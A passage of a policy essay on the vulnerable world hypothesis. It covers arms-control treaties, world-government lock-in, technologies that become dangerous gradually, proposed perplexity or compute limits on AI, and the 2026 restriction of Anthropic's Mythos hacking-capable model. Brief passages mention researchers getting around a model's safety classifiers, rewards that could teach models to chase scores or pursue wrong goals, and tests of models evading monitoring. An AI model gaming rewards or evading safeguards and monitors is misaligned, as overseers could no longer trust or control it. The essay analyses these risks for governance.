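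By 2006, 183 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol, and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent. According to an encyclopedia article, *Montreal Protocol*, the ozone layer is projected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

| | Baruch Plan | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What countries had to give up | The most powerful weapon in the world, or the chance to build it | Useful chemicals that industry was learning to replace |
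| Result of acting alone | Exposure to any rival that cheated | A net gain for the United States and some others |
| Who went first | Each side wanted the other to | The United States, which had already banned most CFC sprays |
| Penalty | Punishment by an authority that did not yet exist | Loss of trade with members |
| Effect of one cheat | One hidden arsenal could threaten everyone | A slightly slower recovery |

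The United States led the way on ozone but later rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Sunstein attributes the rejection to influential studies which found that Kyoto would cost Americans more than they gained, even if every country complied. Cheap substitutes therefore explain more of the Montreal Protocol's success than goodwill towards the environment does. The same treaty might have failed in a history Bostrom imagines, where CFCs were far more useful to industry and caused severe but delayed warming.

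The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that states can contain a Type-2b danger without a world government when substitutes are affordable. It is much weaker evidence about Type-1 and Type-2a dangers. A treaty that cut the number of unpoliced germ laboratories by 95 per cent would still leave 5 per cent of them unpoliced, and nobody has found a substitute for nuclear weapons that governments think would protect them as well.

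### Nuclear arms control in late 2026

The United States and Russia have had no binding limit on their nuclear arsenals since their last agreement, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. As the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) explains, the treaty had been weakening for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the covid pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, although it promised to respect the limits.

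President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not accept. Trump wants a treaty that includes China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). American officials met Russian officials in Geneva in February and planned to meet Chinese officials the next day. Fakti.bg's *Reuters: US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026) reports that Russia wants any new agreement to take account of the British and French arsenals.

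These demands could turn a negotiation between two countries into one between five. If each country independently had an 80 per cent chance of accepting a given text, the chance of all of them accepting it would be 64 per cent with two countries and 33 per cent with five. However, excluding China would leave its arsenal free to grow, which would make the other two less willing to accept limits.

In November the three leaders met in Shenzhen. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that China was still resisting a three-way treaty that month, and points to China's smaller arsenal. In December, the Arms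 Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) announced that the three countries plan to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Such talks could make an accidental war less likely, but they are far from agreed limits, and even further from the inspections that a safe first strike would require.

### When there is less warning than a treaty needs

Bostrom's worry that a warning could come too late applies to treaties as well as to surveillance, because negotiations can take decades. Some countries will hold out for a better deal, and by the time the last one is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind. His main evidence is the Cold War. Both sides knew that nuclear war could destroy them, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Bostrom accepts that a greater danger might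 have produced a greater effort, but he thinks that possibility is a shaky basis for civilization's survival.

Even the Montreal Protocol took 13 years from the first scientific warning, or two from the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. Nobody knows how much warning the next dangerous technology will give. Suppose it will be between one day and 10,000 days (about 27 years), with each tenfold range equally likely. A negotiation that took 13 years would then finish in time in only about 8 per cent of cases, and one that took two years in about 28 per cent. Shortening the negotiation might therefore not be enough, though these figures depend heavily on the assumed range.

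The problem would get worse if technology sped up and diplomacy did not. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the historical pace, 130 years' worth of inventions would arrive during 13 years of negotiation. They also imagine the Cuban missile crisis at that speed, compressed to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

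### A superpower that imposes the terms

A single dominant country could act faster than a treaty. Bostrom writes that, under the vulnerable world hypothesis, one superpower could in theory stabilize the world if it were strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. He doesn't claim that this would be desirable or legitimate, and he adds that a world with such a powerful country would already have a weak form of global government.

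For four years after 1945, the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and the largest economy, but it still could not get inspectors into the Soviet Union. This suggests that a superpower could impose containment only if it could search any country's laboratories against that country's will without starting the war it was trying to prevent.

Becoming that strong would also be dangerous, because a rival that expected to lose its independence within a few years might attack while it still could. In the first-strike game, this would raise *q*, the probability that the other side strikes. A country could reduce the danger by becoming dominant gradually or by sharing power with its rivals, but both would take time, and speed was the reason for preferring a superpower to a treaty.

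### A single point of failure

Bostrom acknowledges that a world government could end wars between states, reduce military spending and manage shared problems such as the climate. But he warns that if a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, political progress might stop for good, because nobody could try an alternative and show that it worked better.

Suppose any government has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny over the next century. The chance that everyone lives under tyranny is then one in ten with a single world government, but one in 100,000 if five independent governments each rule a fifth of the world. The expected share of people living under tyranny is 10 per cent in both cases. But in a divided world some people could probably escape, and the free countries could help the others or at least outlast the tyrannies.

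How long such a tyranny would last depends on what could end it. Foreign enemies have destroyed many governments, but a world government would have none. Other governments have fallen to revolts or to struggles over who should succeed a dead ruler. If a government has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years. If the yearly chance is 0.01 per cent, it has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years.

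Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove most of the remaining causes of collapse. AI systems don't have to die, and they could store an exact copy of an institution's goals and check their successors against it. The paper argues that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and enabled it to defend itself. This is a claim about technical feasibility, and nobody has built anything similar. But if it is even roughly right, founding a world government could be as hard to undo as discovering a technology.

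MacAskill and Moorhouse would guard against such an outcome by preventing any one group from gaining too much power. They recommend spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. This protects against tyranny, but it also increases the number of parties that have to comply with any agreement on restraint, and any of them could refuse.

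### Whose security?

Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, argues that governments are wrong to focus on national security, because protecting one state can increase the danger to everyone, as when two states arm themselves against each other. Sears proposes a policy of "existential security" that would aim to protect humankind from threats to civilization and human survival. Under this policy, a government deciding whether to build a new weapon would consider how it affected humanity's chances of survival as well as the state's own.

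Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcome the attempt to think carefully about what security means but worry about what governments would do with it. They draw on a theory that Sears also uses, in which calling something a threat to survival is a political act, because it justifies measures that people would otherwise reject. They raise three main concerns:

- *Who speaks for humanity.* Powerful groups have often claimed to represent humanity or civilization while excluding people they called savages. Treating humanity as one body also hides the fact that some people create much more of the danger than others, and some are much more exposed to it.
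- *When the emergency ends.* A threat is specific and close, like an army at the border. A risk is only a possibility of future harm, and there is always another one. Emergency powers against risks could therefore grow without limit, and Hobson and Corry consider Bostrom's surveillance proposals the most dramatic example so far.
- *Who would act.* The world has no neutral body to protect humanity. In practice the job could fall to a "global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states, which could present its own interests as everyone's.

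The Baruch Plan gives their argument some support. Baruch said that he spoke for the peoples of the world, while the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. Both were partly right, because the plan would have placed the most dangerous work under international control but left the United States as the only country with bombs until the controls were working.

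But a proposal can serve a powerful country and still protect everyone. The Montreal Protocol suited American companies and protected people in countries that had never made CFCs. Hobson and Corry show that security measures taken in humanity's name can be abused, but they don't say how a divided world should stop a state from using a weapon that could kill billions. Refusing to create a central power leaves the existing powers in charge and armed.

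If evidence showed that states could contain such a weapon in time by following their own interests, as many did with CFCs, Sears and Bostrom should presumably accept it as an answer to their case. The record on nuclear weapons gives them little reason to expect states to do this. Hobson and Corry's objections suggest a different test, whether the people under an authority could define its task, challenge its decisions and take away its powers. A treaty could meet much of that test by covering only named technologies, giving weak states a real vote and expiring unless its members renewed it. For a Type-1 technology, though, every renewal would give each of 195 states another chance to leave.

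## Technologies that become dangerous by degrees

A treaty that bans a named technology works only if governments can agree on when that technology exists. In the "easy nukes" thought experiment there would be little doubt, because Szilard suddenly discovers a simple way to make nuclear weapons. Many real technologies arrive more slowly. DNA synthesis became dangerous gradually, as prices fell, machines got smaller, and more people learned to use the synthesized DNA. AI models also improve from one version to the next, and it is hard to say which version counts as the discovery.

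### Changes to the urn

Bostrom refines his simple urn metaphor in several ways, and one refinement suits gradual technologies best. He makes the urn "highly tubular", so that people can reach some balls only after removing the ones above them. A society with flint axes, for example, is unlikely to also have jet planes. Many ordinary inventions therefore come before any very advanced danger, and people can see roughly how far down the urn they have got. But most of these inventions are worth having for their own sake, and the last one before the black ball may look much like the others.

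All these changes leave each ball's color fixed. Readers of the paper have also proposed that every ball drawn recolors those still in the urn. A century of progress in medicine lightened some of the remaining balls, because a future engineered germ would now be somewhat less dangerous than it would have been in 1900. Draws can also darken balls, since the published genetic sequence of a dangerous virus was of little use to an attacker until companies could make DNA from a written sequence.

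Recoloring matters because the original picture makes disaster look inevitable. Bostrom writes that if the urn contains a black ball and research continues, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out". Let *p₁* be the chance of drawing a black ball in the first decade, *p₂* the chance in the second, and so on. Then

*probability of never drawing one = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …*

If the chance of drawing a black ball stays at 1 per cent per decade, civilization has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and its chance of lasting longer falls towards zero over time. If protective inventions instead cut the chance by a tenth every decade, the chances for all future decades add up to 10 per cent, so civilization has about a 90 per cent chance of never drawing a black ball. If dangerous combinations accumulate faster than protection does, the chance rises and civilization is likely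 to end sooner. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth.

Nielsen gives a different reason to doubt that people will discover every possible technology. There are so many ways to arrange matter and information that he thinks most possible technologies will never be discovered. This is only mildly reassuring, since people don't search at random.

### When the danger lies in a combination

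Nielsen came to think that whether an easy recipe for ruin exists depends on accidents of history, as well as on the laws of physics and the technology a civilization already has. For example, whether a molecule can cause a pandemic depends on how well the immune systems that happen to exist can make antibodies against it. He had earlier thought that only physics and existing technology mattered.

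He therefore attributes danger to whole "technia", meaning roughly all of a civilization's technologies and their surroundings. The question then is which technia people can reach, given how they govern themselves, and whether they are likely to pass through one in which catastrophe is almost inevitable. This is more like crossing difficult country than drawing lots, because a civilization can leave a dangerous technium as well as enter it, and some paths of development avoid it.

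The vulnerable world hypothesis still applies to technologies that become dangerous by degrees, because its precise version refers to "a set of capabilities" rather than a single discovery. People could assemble such a set over fifty years without any one capability being dangerous by itself. Bostrom also counts scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organizing people as technologies, so the last piece wouldn't have to be a machine.

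His four types do not fit gradual change equally well. He defines Type-2a and Type-2b vulnerabilities by "some level of technology", which suits gradual change, but Type-1 and Type-0 by "some technology". This hardly matters for Type-1, because ease of use is a matter of degree and a technology can become easy enough to use over several years. Type-0 is harder to fit, because disaster is supposed to follow when people discover the technology, and the remedy is caution before the first use. If a technology has no clear first use, nobody knows when to be cautious.

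In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability begins when someone discovers the dangerous capability. If the capability develops gradually, the first attack could happen while people are still arguing about whether the vulnerability exists.

### The fragile world

Manheim (2020), in *The fragile world hypothesis*, considers a world that could collapse without any black ball. He argues that a certain kind of complexity makes a society fragile, that growing fragility might be inevitable, and that, if so, fragile worlds would be a subclass of Bostrom's vulnerable worlds. According to EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, the claim is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will rise until a shock large enough for complete collapse is almost certain.

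A simple calculation shows how this might happen. Suppose that whenever one important system fails, such as a power grid, a port or a payment network, it brings down *R* others on average. If *R* is below 1, a single failure leads to

*total failures = 1 ÷ (1 − R)*

If each failure causes an average of *R* others, the average total, including the first failure, is 2 when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *R* exceeds 1, failures can keep spreading until no vulnerable systems are left. Neutrons multiply in the same way in Szilard's chain reaction. A company that cuts its spare stock or moves to the same supplier as its competitors raises *R* too slightly for anyone to notice, but such changes can add up over years until a shock that would once have faded could bring down much of the economy.

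Type-2b is the closest match in Bostrom's scheme, since many people each do something slightly harmful for ordinary reasons, as they do when they emit carbon dioxide. But regulators can measure those emissions in tonnes, whereas they may learn the value of *R* only after a cascade. Surveillance of individuals would be useless because nobody is planning to cause harm.

The hypothesis makes a strong claim, since complexity can also reduce fragility. Engineers add circuit breakers and backup routes, which lower *R*, and a large world economy can send help to a region in trouble. Collapse becomes almost certain only if fragility outweighs these protections in the long run. Manheim sets out conditions under which it would and argues that they may hold, which makes the fragile world a possibility worth checking for rather than an established trend.

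### How smooth progress can have a sudden effect

Even when a technology improves steadily, its effects can change quickly. Imagine a task of 100 steps in which any mistake ruins the result, and a machine whose error rate per step halves every year. The machine's chance of succeeding is (1 − error rate) to the power of 100.

| Year | Error rate per step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
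| 0 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 4% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 78% |

The machine improves at a constant rate. Someone who tests it in year 1 will see it fail almost every time and may reasonably call it useless, but by year 3 it will succeed more than a third of the time.

How reliable the machine has to be depends on who is using it. A hospital or a bank might wait until well after year 5 to use it. An attacker who can tolerate failure might find it good enough in year 2, when five independent tries give an even chance of at least one success. So a capability could become useful for harm before it is dependable enough for most legitimate work, unless a failed attempt alerts the police.

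The effect is real, but the table exaggerates it for machines that can notice and correct their own mistakes. A popular account of computer chess also makes it seem more dramatic than it is. In that account, engines gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and a grandmaster who expected to win 90 per cent of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90 per cent ten years later. On the Elo scale, a player who leads by *d* points has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a 90 per cent score requires a lead of about 380 points. Going from 380 points ahead to 380 behind at 50 points a year would take about 15 years, so either the engines improved faster than 50 points a year or the reversal took longer than ten years.

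The replacement of horses is a weaker example of gradual improvement causing sudden change, because a new invention explains much of the suddenness. Engineers improved steam engines for two centuries while horses remained in wide use. Cars and tractors then replaced most American horses within a few decades, but they ran mainly on petrol engines.

Programmers often say that in 2025, AI coding agents went from somewhat useful to doing much of the programming in about nine months, with no obvious sudden change in how companies built them. This seems to match the middle rows of the table, though the evidence is largely programmers' impressions.

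OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, relates language models' abilities to their "loss", or log-perplexity. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts, as the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in steps. Below 0.8, models showed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those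 levels.

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. This difference compounds with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the better model gives the correct text a probability about 10 billion times as high as the other model does. Predicting text isn't the same as finishing a task, so this is only an analogy with the table, but it suggests why a small change in an average could matter so much.

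These figures are weaker evidence that smooth progress can have sudden effects, because the progress wasn't smooth. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell steeply. The recent breakthroughs in mathematics came during the steep fall. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The arithmetic behind the threshold effect is sound, but in AI the effect is mixed with real acceleration, and either one shortens the warning.

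### How quickly a capability becomes affordable

A capability can also become dangerous by getting cheaper, without improving at all. If something costs *C* today and its cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will cost *C* ÷ *g^t* after *t* years. Someone with a budget of *B* can therefore afford it after

*t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(g) years*

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall a hundredfold in about 1.8 years.

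| Fall in cost needed | Years if the cost halves annually | Years at 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 times | 19.9 | 5.4 |

In the last row, the cost of a project would fall from $1 billion, which a government could pay, to $1,000. Because the formula is logarithmic, even an enormous gap in funding adds little time. A developer can't stop the fall in cost by keeping its own model private, since competitors can build something similar.

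As a dangerous technology gets cheaper, more people become able to use it. Suppose ten organizations can afford a weapon today, and each tenfold fall in its cost lets ten times as many people afford it. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, a million people could afford it after about four and a half years. If one person in a million is willing to use it, at least one of them probably would by then.

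But Epoch AI's estimate covers the cost of reaching a benchmark score, not the cost of causing harm. An attack may also take materials, equipment and practical skill, which don't get cheaper at the same rate. A hypothetical project might need $10 million of expert advice and $1 million of equipment. If AI makes the advice 13 times cheaper every year and the equipment price doesn't change, the total falls from $11 million to about $1.8 million after one year and $1.06 million after two, but never below $1 million. Controls on a choke point such as enriched uranium could therefore still work even if anyone could consult an expert weapon designer. A cyberattack needs hardly any materials, so its cost could follow the price of AI much more closely.

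### Whether gradual arrival helps

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) made the optimistic case that a gradual transition to powerful AI would be better than a sudden one, because people and institutions would have time to see what was happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks, and put regulation in place. It also argued that releasing weaker systems first would make it less likely that society had only one chance to get things right. In the original urn model, by contrast, society might get no warning before it draws the black ball.

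This works only if the harm becomes visible while it is still small. In one version of Bostrom's "worse global warming", greenhouse gases build up for a long time with little noticeable effect, and then temperatures rise sharply, so the warning comes suddenly even though the cause is gradual. The fragile world has the same problem if small shocks keep fading until *R* gets close to 1.

Institutions also have to adapt faster than the danger grows. Suppose the first serious incident happens when an attack costs $10 million, and the danger becomes intolerable when an attack costs $100,000. Governments would have 6.6 years to respond if the cost halved each year, but less than two if it fell 13-fold each year. The American government took 16 years to go from voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders to a rule for the scientists it funds.

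Gradual change also leaves people without an obvious moment to act. Each new version of a technology is only slightly riskier than the last and brings visible benefits. If each of 100 versions adds a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a regulator who compares every version with its predecessor might approve them all, and the combined risk would be about 9.5 per cent. A shock can make agreement easier, as the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole probably did for the Montreal Protocol.

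Waiting for a shock is risky when the first one could be a catastrophe. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) argues that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limitations, so policymakers face many risks that they can't yet observe but could emerge quickly. Regulating a danger that doesn't exist yet is hard, but if governments wait until they understand it rigorously, the risk of catastrophe may already be too high.

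A threshold set in advance doesn't always settle when to act. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz describes an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It judged that AI's own contribution to research was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold called "dramatic acceleration", and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who compared the policy with the report, thought the company had apparently already crossed it. Even if the policy had set the limit at exactly twofold, the uncertainty range was wide enough that people could still have disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it.

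On balance, a technology that becomes dangerous gradually seems better than a sudden black ball, because people at least have a chance to study the danger as it develops. The advantage is greater if they agree beforehand on what would make them stop.

### Drawing a line on a continuous scale

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed such an agreement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) argues for limits on how capable superintelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise over time, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The paper suggests using perplexity as the measure, alongside other evaluations. Altman called this "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

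Pachocki had explained a week earlier that developers would commit not to go below an agreed loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

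Such a line is attractive because it creates the moment of decision that a gradual technology lacks. It only has to come before the danger does, just as a speed limit can be useful even though no driver becomes unsafe at exactly that speed. But somebody still has to choose the number, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit based on past models could be far too strict or far too lax for the next one.

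The scale is also hard to interpret because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. It must be above zero, since text is partly unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 per cent of the remaining avoidable error if the minimum is 0.6, but only 13 per cent if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so the limits would have to be set closer together just as the remaining distance became harder to judge.

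Different companies' scores aren't directly comparable either. Suppose one company's software splits a passage into 250 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.8 per token, for a total of 200. A rival's software splits the same passage into 200 longer tokens. If the rival's model predicts the passage equally well, its total loss will also be 200, but its loss per token will be 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters would solve this problem, but companies also test on different texts and train on different data. Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty and thinks developers who are willing to share information can find a way to compare models.

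On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to collaborate on shared measures, but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's proposed AI speed limit"), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

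| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss also fails to track capability across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which have almost identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. This is strong evidence against using loss alone, but weaker evidence against the actual proposal, since Pachocki lists the same weakness and wants other measurements too.

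Kaplan also expects that a company under the limit would want its loss to look high. It could, for instance, leave most computer code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. If companies couldn't improve pretraining, they would also rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that badly designed rewards could then teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals, so the limit could push developers towards a riskier way of building AI.

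Uranium enrichment is a continuous scale on which it is possible to set a good limit. The exact figure of 3.67 per cent, which Iran accepted in 2015, is not special, but the proportion of uranium-235 is a physical quantity that every laboratory measures in the same way. Low-enriched uranium also can't be used in a bomb unless it is enriched further, whereas later training can make a language model more dangerous. Finally, inspectors could visit the plants. A limit based on perplexity has none of these three advantages, at least until companies agree on a common test and let outsiders run it.

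According to IT之家, Kaplan would also use capability benchmarks taken after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, and resident outside auditors. He would have companies wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. Several measures together would be harder to game than one, but each needs maintenance. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, once a standard exam for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 per cent, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. A limit based on those scores would have stopped distinguishing between models within a few years.

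Regulators have already faced this problem with computing power. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Anthropic supported that figure as a starting point, but IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models took under 10²⁶ FLOPs") reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less, including some of the most advanced. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same ability by two-thirds each year, an illustrative rate, that tenfold reduction would offset only about 2.1 years of progress.

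## Restricting powerful AI models

A limit on perplexity or computing power would restrain models that nobody has built yet. In 2026, Anthropic tried to restrict an existing model that it considered too dangerous to put on general sale. Two months later, the American government tried to control who could use the model's successors. These attempts give some idea of how long a company or a government can confine an AI capability to a chosen group.

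### Who got Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers didn't know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples, all of which developers have since fixed:

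- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing anything wrong.
- Several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, could together turn an ordinary user's account into complete control of the machine. The model found them and worked out how to combine them by itself.

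Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. This is an example of von Neumann's problem of separating useful technology from harmful technology, since a company that wants to sell a model that is very good at programming will also make it very good at hacking.

Anthropic did not make the model generally available. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. By early June the group had grown to about 200 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

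Sharing the model with more organizations protects more software but, as with Szilard's secret, makes leaks harder to prevent. If each organization had a hypothetical 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be about 39 per cent with 50 organizations and 87 per cent with 200.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Screening DNA orders involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

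### The June directive

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

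Lutnick didn't explain the danger. Anthropic later learned that officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to a person familiar with the matter, the government also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

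Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the Amazon technique had turned up only a few minor flaws. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce a demonstration of how to exploit one of them. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if the conclusion is correct, the directive removed very little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

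The law was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the government was treating remote use of a model as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that letting customers use software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote use. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Members of Congress asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the public notice process that the law sets out for controlling new technologies.

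The directive lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in return the company promised the government earlier access to future models for testing and trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts efforts to govern AI internationally.

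The episode shows that a government can get a model withdrawn worldwide within hours if one company runs the model on computers it controls. It is much weaker evidence that the government can choose the right model to withdraw or keep the capability from spreading by other means.

### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic had expected many other companies to build similar models within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. OpenAI, its closest American rival, took less time. Its GPT-5.5 appeared the same month as Mythos Preview, and Britain's AI Security Institute counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that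 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, less than three months after the Mythos announcement, at first only to a short list of government-approved partners.

Open-weight models took longer to catch up. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

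In July, open-weight models were still much worse than Mythos at building exploits. A security executive whose company had found GLM-5.2 better than Claude at detecting one kind of flaw told SC Media that "nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos at producing working attacks. British and American government testers found the same weakness in Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models took complete control of the target program in 20 of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. But Kimi K3 finished the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts.

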